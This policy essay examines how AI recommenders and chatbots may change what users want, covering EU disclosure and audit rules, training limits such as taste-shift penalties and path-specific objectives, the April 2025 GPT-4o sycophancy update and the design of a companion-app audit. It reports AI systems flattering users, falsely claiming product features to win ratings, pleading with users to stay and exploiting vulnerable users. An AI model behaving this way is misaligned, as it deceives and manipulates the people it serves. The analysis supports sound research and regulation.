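Articles 27 and 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act require both disclosure and user control. Article 27 requires online platforms, other than small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria behind their recommendations and why some criteria count for more than others. If a platform offers several ways to rank posts, users must be able to switch easily and at any time. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling,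 which means the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

A chronological feed of accounts the user follows meets this requirement, but so could a list of the most popular posts in the country. That list isn't tailored to an individual's weaknesses, but it can still favour whatever makes most people angry. Article 27 also lets a company describe its criteria in general terms. A user who reads that a feed selects "posts you may find interesting" learns little about whether it has changed her interests.

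Neither article requires companies to publish how many people switch, so take-up is hard to establish. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, 24 per cent of participants who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, but they were American volunteers, so this isn't an estimate of take-up under European law. Take-up also depends on whether the choice lasts. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep a feed without profiling once they had chosen it, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to the profiled one.

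Suppose 10 in every 100 users would develop an unwanted craving for outrage clips, and a feed without profiling halves the risk. If users have to opt in to that feed and 5 in 100 do, it prevents about 0.25 of those 10 cases. If it is the default and 5 in 100 opt out, it prevents about 4.75. The difference could be larger, because the people who look for the setting may already be the most careful.

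Even users who switch may do so too late, because they may still follow accounts the algorithm introduced, as users did in the experiment on X. A more useful option would also let them review those accounts and unfollow them all at once.

### Rankings in the user's own words, or from someone else

Users could describe the feed they want instead of choosing between two. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, an interview seemed to identify what people wanted better than manual settings did, which suggests that many find it hard to express that through settings. But the study doesn't show whether people would keep using the new feed.

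Designers must also decide what the software should do when a user asks for fewer outrage clips and then clicks on every one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same difficulty in training models to support people's autonomy, because what people want in the moment can differ from what they want after reflection. A control that learns from clicks without telling the user could undo their instructions within weeks, so it should at least ask the user first.

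Middleware is software from an outside company or group that ranks or filters a platform's posts for the user. Bluesky, a social network, lets people choose feeds that others have built. A browser extension like Piccardi and colleagues' could offer a similar choice on a platform that doesn't cooperate.

Middleware would give platforms less control over what their users see. A music lover could choose a ranking from a radio station, and a parent could choose one from a children's charity. But if the company supplying the ranking earns more when people keep scrolling, it has the same incentive as the platform. It may also need access to posts that the user's friends shared privately. And users may choose a ranking that hides the other political side, as the ranking based on what users said they wanted did in Milli and colleagues' study.

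A useful control for chatbots might let users set how warm the model is. But people in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked the warm versions more, so many users would probably leave the warmth turned up. An option to delete the model's memories might protect privacy without reducing attachment, since memory made little difference to attachment in the trial.

### What if the user's wants have already changed?

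Any control that follows a user's wishes may serve wishes that the system created. The woman who prefers her companion app to her friends would set it to be as affectionate as possible. Someone who has come to enjoy outrage because of her feed may ask for more of it in her own words.

This objection holds for users whose wants have changed completely, but many people's wants seem to be divided, as they were for the Twitter users Milli and colleagues studied. Someone with divided wants can still use a control to act on her considered view. The objection is also weaker when people choose before the system has had time to influence them. A platform could ask new users what they want from it, save the answer, and ask again after they have spent a few weeks away from the feed.

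The earlier answer shouldn't automatically override what the user wants now, because that would lock her into her old preferences. It is useful because the system didn't produce it, so she can compare her present wants against it. If she sees both and still prefers the new want, a control can do little more to protect her, and any further protection has to come from limits on the product itself.

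### Who else can use the information

Disclosure can be useful even if it doesn't protect the person who reads it. If a platform publishes its ranking criteria and when it changed them, researchers can check whether users' behaviour changed at the same time, although they would need access to data to find out why. A school that knows a tutoring chatbot was trained to maximise use can reject it or write a different aim into the contract, so pupils don't have to notice the influence to be protected from it. Gallegos and colleagues similarly say that AI labels may have other benefits, even if reducing persuasion isn't a good reason to require them.

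In court, lawyers can compare a company's public statement about what its system optimises with its internal documents. If a company says its feed ranks posts by relevance, but its engineers chose the ranking because it increased late-night use, a regulator may be able to prove deception without proving that anyone's wants changed. Proving that an advertisement was unlabelled is also much easier than proving manipulation.

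Companies may defend themselves by arguing that a user who saw a warning made an informed decision. The experiments on writing assistants give courts a good reason to be sceptical. A company that relies on a warning should have to show that people who saw it were less affected than people who didn't.

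## Which design limits have been proposed, and do they work?

Researchers have proposed limits on what AI systems learn to pursue, how they treat users, and what data and business models they rely on. Limits on training have reduced unwanted changes in users' tastes in simulations, and one of them led people to choose better products in an experiment. Rules about behaviour are easier to adopt, but OpenAI released a flattering chatbot in April 2025 despite its own rule against flattery, partly because it had no release test for flattery. The case for limits on data and business models still depends mostly on argument.

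### Penalising changes in taste

A company that wants to avoid changing its users' tastes first has to predict what a new recommender would do to them. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed doing this before release, using records that platforms already keep:

1. Collect what past users saw and what they chose.
2. Assume a rule that links tastes to choices. In theirs, people are most likely to pick the item that best suits their current taste, but sometimes pick another.
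3. Train a model to estimate a user's taste from everything she has seen and chosen so far. Nobody can observe the taste itself, so the model learns by checking whether its estimate, combined with the rule, predicts her next choice.
4. Let the new recommender offer items to a simulated user, let the model choose for her, add the choice to her history and repeat. Many such runs show where users' tastes would probably go.

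The company then has to decide which changes to accept. Carroll and colleagues didn't try to define a good taste. They treated two paths as safe: one in which the user keeps her initial taste, and one in which her taste develops as it would if a recommender picked items at random. During training, the system scores each item three times:

score = *r*(current taste) + ν₁*r*(initial taste) + ν₂*r*(taste under random recommendations)

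Here *r* is how much the item would appeal to someone with that taste, and ν₁ and ν₂ are the weights on the two safe paths. An item that appeals only to a changed taste scores low on the second and third terms, so the system has less to gain from the change.

In the hypothetical video app, a user whose taste has changed clicks on 60 per cent of outrage clips, but with her old taste she would have clicked on 10 per cent. She clicks on 40 per cent of documentaries with either taste. Suppose all three terms count equally, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, and random recommendations would not have changed her taste. An outrage clip then scores 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 and a documentary scores 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.2, so the app no longer gains by changing her taste.

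But in that app, random recommendations would probably change her taste. If half of them were clips, each with a 10 per cent chance of changing her, she would have an 81 per cent chance of having changed after 32 items. Once she had changed, a clip would score slightly more than a documentary, and the penalty would no longer protect her. The effects of a random feed depend on what the company has in its catalogue, so the feed is not neutral.

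Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. They set up the simulation so that a recommender could earn more by moving users towards tastes that made their choices predictable. The table shows the average total appeal of the items users chose, measured against each of the three tastes.

| Training goal | Current taste | Initial taste | Taste under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
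| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30 per cent compared with unrestricted long-run training. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising probably wouldn't. Engagement was about 8 per cent lower than with a recommender that considers only the next choice.

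These results assume perfect knowledge of how the simulated users' tastes worked. When the recommender trained on a model estimated from logs, the penalty still prevented most of the shift. The estimated model was less reliable as a safety check. It ranked the recommenders in the right order but overrated the worst one, the unpenalised long-run recommender. That recommender's three scores totalled 6.33, but the model put the total at 8.91. A company could therefore use such a model more confidently to choose between two recommenders than to declare one of them safe.

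### Removing the reward for influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposed a narrower limit. The method stops the system from getting any reward through a change in users' tastes, but does not penalise the change itself.

A good recommendation can increase later clicks because the user trusts the service and comes back, or because it changes what she likes. Farquhar and colleagues want a recommender to get credit for clicks that come from her loyalty but not for those that come from her changed taste. They call her taste "delicate" because designers can't easily specify what it should be and a system can easily manipulate it.

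Ordinary training values an action *a* at *U*(*a*, *z*ₐ), where *z*ₐ is the taste the user would have after it. A path-specific objective instead values it at *U*(*a*, *z*_d), where *z*_d is the taste the user would have had under some default action *d*. The designer predicts this default taste and uses it to score every possible action, regardless of how the action would actually change the user's taste.

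Suppose the default is that the video app's user keeps her current taste. A clip is then worth 0.1 and a documentary 0.4, however many rounds remain, because the calculation no longer includes the possible gain from changing her taste. If a friend gets her interested in outrage clips, the app starts from her new taste and shows her clips, so this version largely avoids the objection that protecting people's preferences would freeze them.

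The same flexibility lets an agent benefit from harm it causes by accident. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' toy examples, an agent can reach an ice cream before it melts only by pushing a man into a river. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round. But if it knocks him in by accident, it takes the shortcut, and its objective gives it no reason to help him out of the water. A recommender that had changed a user's taste by accident would likewise keep serving the new taste.

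Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. It slowed the drift in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But much of the drift remained. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the simulation assumed that people grow more interested in whatever they see.

The method is therefore safe only if unintended influence rarely does harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and admit that it is hard to prove. In their example, the posts that most interest a user would also radicalise him. A recommender could show him those posts with no incentive to radicalise anyone. The method would also do little to stop people's tastes from narrowing, which might happen when millions of them see the same defaults. Carroll and colleagues' penalty is broader because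 it applies to any shift away from the safe paths, whatever the cause.

Path-specific objectives are also difficult to use in practice. Beyond a single step, experiments on users can't separate the effect that runs through their tastes from other effects without further assumptions, so the designer needs a simulation of how people change. Carroll and colleagues' method also needs one. Both papers tested only simulated users, and published trials of either method on real users are hard to find.

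### Rating a chatbot after the outcome

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can earn approval with a pleasant answer that turns out badly later. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none, the chatbot may tell her that one of the shop's televisions has it, because she will be pleased until she gets it home. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delayed the rating until the rater knew what the customer had bought and whether it met her needs. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and could harm real customers, so a language model simulated the customer's decision and its outcome, and also did the rating.

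Liang and colleagues then tested the resulting chatbots on 200 people in an imaginary shop.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once people knew the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Quality of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

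In this experiment, the limit made the chatbot more useful and barely reduced immediate satisfaction. The method corrected false beliefs about products, but the experiment couldn't detect a change in what anyone wanted because the researchers assigned participants their requirements, such as 8K resolution.

If the chatbot changes what people want instead, a delayed rating can make the problem worse, because Alice would highly rate the assistant that soothed her until she stopped caring about her health. A rating meant to protect people's wants would have to measure whether they are glad to have those wants, preferably after some time away from the product.

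New ratings may also come too late in training to remove flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. The models learned to imitate example responses before they were trained on preferred answers. After the imitation stage, they already scored at least 92 per cent as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

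Yang and colleagues conclude that developers should also screen the text and example answers used earlier in training. They studied small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and followed standard published training recipes. Those recipes don't include training on the reactions of a product's own users. GPT-4o is an example of what can happen when a developer adds such training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

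OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

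OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company trusted the favourable results of its other tests and its user trial. According to four OpenAI employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times, users in the trial were more likely to come back to this version daily. A trial that counts return visits can therefore favour a version that should not be released.

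The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It then changed its release process:

- Tests for sycophancy became part of the decision to release a model.
- Problems with personality, reliability or deception can block a release even when users in a trial like the model.
- Hands-on testing counts for more, and some users can volunteer to try a model early.
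- Release notes list known limitations.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when a flattering answer disappoints people later, but not when they come to enjoy the flattery.

Restoring the old version didn't remove the underlying problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. When OpenAI ended access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in February 2026, the model was still the company's highest-scoring for sycophancy, according to Silberling's *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (2026). The case is good evidence that a release test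 can miss flattery, but nobody measured whether the update lastingly changed what its users wanted.

### Published rules for chatbots

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the *Model Spec* as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI says it won't allow anyone to use its models for manipulation or for "undermining human autonomy", a commitment that mainly concerns misuse by other people. The same edition also tells the models to respect users' ties to others and discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot.

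Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. It judges reliance partly by whether the person would endorse it on reflection. It also treats an attempt to influence someone as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it. Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for models powerful enough to change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That threshold concerns what a model could do if someone misused it, so a mildly flattering assistant would fall well below it.

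Anthropic's rule comes closest to covering changes in what people want, but the woman who prefers her companion app to her friends would endorse her reliance on the app. None of these rules includes a way to measure whether users' wants have changed. The GPT-4o case also shows that a rule achieves little until someone tests whether the model follows it.

### Warmth, memory, goodbyes and referral

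More specific limits are easier to test. The table compares five that companies or regulators could apply to companions and assistants.

| Limit | What the chatbot would do | Relevant evidence | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking | Stop claiming feelings and experiences of its own | A month with warm versions raised interest in AI companionship without improving social or emotional health | People like colder versions less |
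| No flattery | Disagree when the user is wrong | Users in OpenAI's trial preferred the flattering GPT-4o | Some users may leave |
| Less memory | Forget personal details between conversations | Memory made little difference to attachment in a month-long trial, though OpenAI has seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases | Users have to repeat themselves |
| No pleas to stay | Accept a goodbye | Pleas kept people talking, mostly through curiosity and anger | The company loses some viewing time |
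| Referral to other people | Suggest calling a friend or seeing a professional | Little evidence on whether people make the call | The suggestion may hurt someone who has nobody |

A ban on companion chatbots pleading with users to stay has the strongest case. Users would lose very little, and nobody would have to decide whether people should want an AI companion.

A rule that banned only the most affectionate chatbots could push companies towards moderate warmth, the level at which interest in AI companionship peaked in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The evidence that memory increases attachment is too weak to justify banning it on those grounds, although a company might still let users turn memory off during emotional conversations.

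Many people would welcome being referred to friends and family, but a chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with advice to call a friend would soon become tiresome. Researchers could test referral in a month-long trial in which the chatbot makes occasional, specific suggestions to a random half of the participants. For example, it could ask a man who is getting divorced whether he has told his brother. If that half contacted friends and family more often than the other half, and still did so some months later, referral would have protected their contact with other people, which a reminder that the chatbot is software doesn't do.

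### Data about human weaknesses

In a November 2025 article in the magazine *Noema*, Skladany proposed barring companies from training AI on data about human weaknesses, on the theory that a system can't exploit weaknesses it never learned about. The ban would apply before anyone had been harmed, and a regulator wouldn't need to prove what happened in a particular conversation.

Keeping human weakness out of training data is difficult because ordinary writing is full of it, including the jealousy and vanity in novels. Some of that material is also useful, since a chatbot trained on nothing about addiction would be little help to someone trying to stop drinking. A system can also discover weaknesses through trial and error. Williams and Carroll's models learned which simulated users were vulnerable because exploiting them earned approval, so removing psychology textbooks from the training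 data might not have prevented the manipulation.

A narrower ban looks more workable. A law could stop companies from using an individual's moods, late-night habits or confessions to choose what to sell her, while still letting them use general knowledge about people. Investigators could at least request records of which data an advertising system used. This ban would not stop a feed from changing people's tastes using only their clicks.

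### Separating advertising from answers

OpenAI says advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT writes. A strict separation between advertising and answers would also have to cover how the company trains and selects its models. Suppose it compares two versions of a chatbot, neither of which sees an advertiser's name. One mentions products slightly more often when users are bored, which creates more openings for advertisements. If the company keeps that version because it earns more, advertising has influenced the answers even though no advertiser asked for it.

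To prevent this, the company would have to keep advertising revenue out of both the training reward and the decision about which version to release. Revenue could still influence both indirectly if the company rewarded or selected for engagement, because longer conversations leave room for more advertisements.

The cost would depend on how much the company relies on that income. ChatGPT's annualised advertising revenue is $1 billion, less than a dollar for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users. That figure could rise a great deal, because the business is new and many users see no advertisements. Introducing a separation now would probably be much cheaper than doing so once a company depends on the money.

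### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars want technology companies to owe their users loyalty, as doctors do their patients. A doctor who recommends an operation because she needs the fee has wronged her patient, even if the operation does no harm. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies that collect sensitive information should be "information fiduciaries", with duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later proposed a duty of loyalty that would forbid companies from designing products or using data against the interests of people who trust them. The Data Care Act, a 2018 US Senate bill, included such a duty, but Congress didn't pass it.

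For companion apps, a duty of loyalty could fill a gap in existing law. The woman who lost interest in her friends may not have suffered significant harm under the EU's AI Act. But a court applying the duty could ask whether the company used her loneliness to keep her on the app when its interests and hers conflicted. An internal message that recommended a tactic because lonely users stayed longer would be strong evidence that the company did.

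Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that the comparison with doctors fails. Medicine is organised around the patient's health, whereas a company that sells attention profits from conflicts with its users, and its directors owe duties to shareholders. This objection is a serious problem for a broad duty that lets each company decide what loyalty means, but it matters less for a short list of forbidden conflicts, such as accepting money to praise a product in an answer that appears neutral. Courts would still struggle with harder cases, because a user's preferences can change and her interests depend partly on which preferences the court considers.

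### Objections from users and competitors

An adult may reasonably want an affectionate chatbot, and a limit on warmth overrides that choice. Supporters of limits can reply that public health already tries to change what people want. Kanwal and Tran point out that health institutions treat the desire to smoke as a legitimate target because addiction, misinformation and exposure help to create it. But that argument could justify far too much if companies or governments applied it to friendship or politics. Limiting what a product does needs less justification than changing what people want, and it can leave room for choice. For example, an app could start with a neutral manner and let an adult turn up the warmth after a week.

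The limits also differ in how much they depend on a theory of wellbeing. A ban on guilt-tripping users who say goodbye requires almost no such theory. For a path-specific objective, designers must decide which parts of a person the system should not try to influence, but they don't have to decide what she should want. A goal of long-term satisfaction and a duty to serve her best interests both require someone to define what is good for her.

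Competition is a greater threat to voluntary limits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that OpenAI restored a warmer tone in October 2025 because users missed GPT-4o's friendliness. That month, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI had also added stricter safeguards to GPT-5. But six months after learning in April what harm an agreeable chatbot could do, it still had a strong reason to make its chatbot more likeable.

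A law could remove some of that pressure by applying the same limit to every company. It would work best for limits that outsiders can check. A regulator can open an app, say goodbye and see whether it responds with a plea to stay. But to verify that a system was trained with a penalty for changing users' tastes, the regulator would need the company's training code, its logs and a believable model of its users.

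## What would an audit have to show, and who could run one?

An audit of preference manipulation would have to show that a product changed what its users want, and that it did so by bypassing or weakening their judgement. The audits European law already requires mostly check whether a platform has met its legal duties. AI developers test their own models mainly to find out whether someone could misuse them to sway the public. A regulator who wanted to know whether a companion app had made people less interested in their friends would need a different kind of audit.

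### Audits under the Digital Services Act

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess the serious risks their services create. They must also do this before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include serious harm to mental wellbeing, and the assessment must consider how the recommender works. A platform could examine changes in what its users want as part of assessing harm to mental wellbeing, but the article doesn't mention such changes.

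Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit, which the Council of the EU describes as an assessment of compliance. The auditor therefore checks whether the platform properly assessed and reduced its risks. A platform could pass with a careful written assessment of addictive design even if nobody had measured what its users want.

The platform also hires the auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines an auditor as an organisation that the audited company "has contracted". Agence Europe's *DSA, the Commission adopts a delegated act to specify steps* reports that the company must verify the auditor's independence. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, rules out auditors with conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Grant Thornton's *Digital Services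 Act (DSA) Article 37 Independent Audit*, an accounting firm's sales page, offers to make "each audit cycle easier".

Platforms have to publish the audit results, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. TikTok became subject to the audit duty in 2023. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's risk assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night. If that finding stands, yearly audits were not enough to ensure an adequate assessment.

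Since October 2025, vetted outside researchers have been able to apply under Article 40 for a platform's internal data to study the same risks. The rules mention the results of a platform's tests comparing versions of a feature, and those results could reveal whether a company kept a version that changed users' tastes.

Platforms have a poor record on a simpler duty in the same article, which is to let researchers use public data. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research, and has preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. Even full access would mostly provide records of behaviour, so researchers would still have to ask users what they want.

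### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them. OpenAI's first version, from 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks and graded it from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion in April of that year. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the *Model Spec*, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected.

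Ten days after the date on that framework, OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. The old category covered a model's ability to persuade people, not its tendency to agree with them, so it might not have caught the problem.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, covers manipulation again. The table compares the main developers' positions.

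| Developer | Where manipulation appears | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In its main safety framework, as a form of misuse | One, which Google calls exploratory |
| OpenAI | In its legal compliance framework, but no longer in its main one | None so far |
| Anthropic | In its legal compliance framework, but not in its main one | Tiers, including a Tier 2 threshold |

The threshold in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers changes in beliefs and behaviour but doesn't mention preferences. Google argues against costly security measures for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. That argument may be reasonable for an influence campaign that journalists can expose, but people are especially likely to miss a slow change in their own preferences.

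When deciding whether a release is acceptable, Google may also consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected. If every company did this, one manipulative product could make the next look acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

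OpenAI says monitoring after release may handle manipulation better than testing before release. This is partly right for changes in what people want, since a short test can't reveal an effect that takes a year. But OpenAI's main examples are influence operations and election interference. Monitoring for those means looking for people who misuse the model, so it would miss an ordinary user who was gradually losing interest in her friends.

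Anthropic's main framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. Manipulation falls under a separate compliance framework (Anthropic, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a version of its Mythos 5.1 model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests had scored within the range for the Tier 2 manipulation threshold. The test involved running an influence campaign against simulated people.

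Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets weren't human and the test seemed saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them. Both reasons are sound, but the company itself set the threshold, ran the test and interpreted the result. It would be better to decide beforehand what should follow an inconclusive result, such as a trial with real people. Others at least test for manipulation regularly too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, includes it among five critical risks.

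### Would new audit laws cover it?

New auditing laws and promises may not help much, because auditors check only the risks they are asked to check. In OpenAI's compliance framework, which draws on California's frontier AI law, an example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That example doesn't cover a gradual change in what two million people want. Illinois's SB 315 would have the same gap if it told auditors to look only for such incidents.

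California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. A register can help a regulator find qualified people and exclude dishonest ones, but it doesn't determine what the auditors look for.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed that developers answer to a government agency with the authority to act on test results, but the proposal doesn't cover manipulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the four risks it does cover: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and AI that automates its own development.

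In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. They could be useful if their job included checking for manipulation, because they could see which versions of a chatbot a company had compared and why it chose the one it did. They would also need access to user data, which a test of dangerous capabilities doesn't require.

### An audit of a companion app

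Suppose a companion app has two million users in the EU, far too few to require an audit under the Digital Services Act. Its chatbot claims to have feelings, messages users who have been away and pleads with those who say goodbye. A regulator suspects that these features make people less interested in human company.

The auditor first states the concern, which is that after a year with these features, fewer users want to take a personal problem to another person. Otherwise, the auditor could test 20 outcomes and, at the usual standard of significance, expect about one to look like an effect by chance.

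The auditor then needs a measure and a threshold. For the measure, users say whom they would choose to talk to about a personal problem, as in the month-long ChatGPT trial, where about four in five included a human in their answer. The app fails if the features lower that share by more than 3 percentage points. Across two million users, 3 points is 60,000 people. How much change to tolerate is a political judgement, so a legislature or regulator should set the threshold, not the company or its auditor.

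If 5,000 people in each group finish the study and about 80 per cent of them choose a human, the margin of error is about 1.6 points either way. The auditor can then apply a rule that leaves little room for argument:

| Measured fall | Range consistent with the data | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | From a rise of 0.6 to a fall of 2.6 | Pass, because the range stays below 3 |
| 2 points | A fall of 0.4 to 3.6 | Inconclusive |
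| 5 points | A fall of 3.4 to 6.6 | Fail, because the range stays above 3 |

An inconclusive result must not count as a pass. With only 500 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 5 points. If the audit measured a fall of 4 points, the true change could be anything from a rise of 1 to a fall of 9, and the company could truthfully announce that the audit had found no statistically significant effect. If the company has to pay for a larger study after an inconclusive result, it gains nothing by running a small one first.

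### Who goes without the features?

The app may already have changed existing users, so the auditor studies 20,000 new ones. A random half get the standard app. The other half, the holdout group, get a plain version that makes no claims about feelings, sends no unprompted messages and doesn't try to keep users talking after they say goodbye.

Refusing the holdout group any companion for a year would be unfair to people who want one, and many would install a rival app. Giving them the plain version avoids these problems, but if it also draws people away from their friends, both groups will change together and the audit won't detect the effect.

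To study the whole app, the auditor could offer a free subscription to a random half of a group of people who have never used it. Suppose 60 per cent of those with the offer use the app, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, and the share who would choose a human falls by 2 points more in the group with the offer. If the offer affects people only by getting them to use the app, the effect on those who joined because of it is:

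effect = 2 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 5 points

Dividing by 0.4 also makes the margin of error 2.5 times as large, so this design needs about six times as many people for the same precision.

Experiments also have an ethical limit. Akbulut and colleagues kept their manipulation studies to low-level harm because they considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm. The audit of the companion app gives the standard version only to people who would have received it anyway, but an independent board should still be able to stop the trial if one group has more mental health crises. Participants should know they are in a study of the app and their social lives, but the auditor can wait until the end to tell them which features the regulator suspects.

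The company might secretly give the participants a gentler version of the standard app. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. To prevent this, the auditor should assign the versions itself and compare them with the app on ordinary accounts that the company can't identify.

### A year of answers and behaviour

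The auditor has to follow everyone for the whole year, including people who delete the app. Suppose half of each group stop answering. If those who stopped in the standard group would have scored 10 points lower than those who continued, and there was no such difference in the plain group, the audit would underestimate the fall by 5 points. Paying people to answer and contacting them directly instead of through the app would both help.

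After a year, participants stop using the app for two weeks before answering the final questions, so their answers don't just reflect the last conversation. The auditor then explains the suspect features and asks whether they are glad of any change. Asking whether they like the app would be much less informative, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting users' judgement received higher approval than average.

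The audit should also check behaviour. Participants could let the auditor count their calls and messages to friends without seeing the content. At the end, they could choose between a free month of the app and a restaurant voucher for two. Some people will choose the voucher simply because they like restaurants, but random assignment should make them about equally common in both groups.

People's answers may not match their behaviour. If people in the standard group still see their friends but say they would rather be on the app, their wants may have changed before their behaviour. If they see their friends less but say they still want to see them just as much, the app may be taking up their time against their wishes. The auditor should decide in advance how to treat each result.

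Because the audit links each person's answers and behaviour over a year, participants have to consent, and an independent body should hold the data and delete it afterwards. The audit can work without the company seeing anyone's answers or the auditor reading anyone's conversations.

The company could also game the survey. If it knew the exact question, it could train its chatbot to praise friendship in the week before, and users might then say they would choose a friend while still wanting the chatbot's company more. The regulator should therefore publish the change it is concerned about and the threshold, so that the company knows the standard, but keep the wording of the questions secret until the study ends. Coaching users to call their friends for a year would be harder than changing their survey answers, and if the company managed it, users might be better off.

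### Choosing the auditor and publishing the result

There is good evidence that it matters who pays the auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Under the usual system, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced pollution.

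A regulator could charge companion-app companies a fee and use it to hire an auditor. The auditor would need to run long trials and surveys, so a university team might be a better choice than an accounting firm.

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are a useful model for independence. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. But Anthropic selects them, with the approval of its independent trustees, and guarantees a full review only in narrow circumstances. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company followed its procedures but doesn't assess whether the outcome was safe.

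The auditor should file the plan with the regulator before the trial starts and publish the result whatever it is, including how many people dropped out. Otherwise, a company could abandon an audit that was going badly. The company may still have good reasons to keep some technical details secret. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment publicly on whether its redactions are justified, and a regulator could require the same.

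### What should follow a failed audit?

If the app failed, the company should have to switch off the suspect features for all users within a set period, say 30 days, and tell them why. It could restore the features only after changing them and passing another audit. Closing the app would be excessive, since the plain version already exists, and could hurt people who rely on it. If most participants approved of the change in their preferences after two weeks away from the app and a full explanation, the regulator could let adults turn the features back on. A company that withholds data or gives participants a special version should be fined, even if its app passes.

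An auditor can't order any of this. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that receives an auditor's recommendations has a month to say how it will follow them or why it won't, and only the Commission can impose a fine. For the smaller companion app, national authorities would have to rely on the AI Act's ban on manipulation or on consumer law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can make outside assessments part of a settlement, but it first needs a case against the company.

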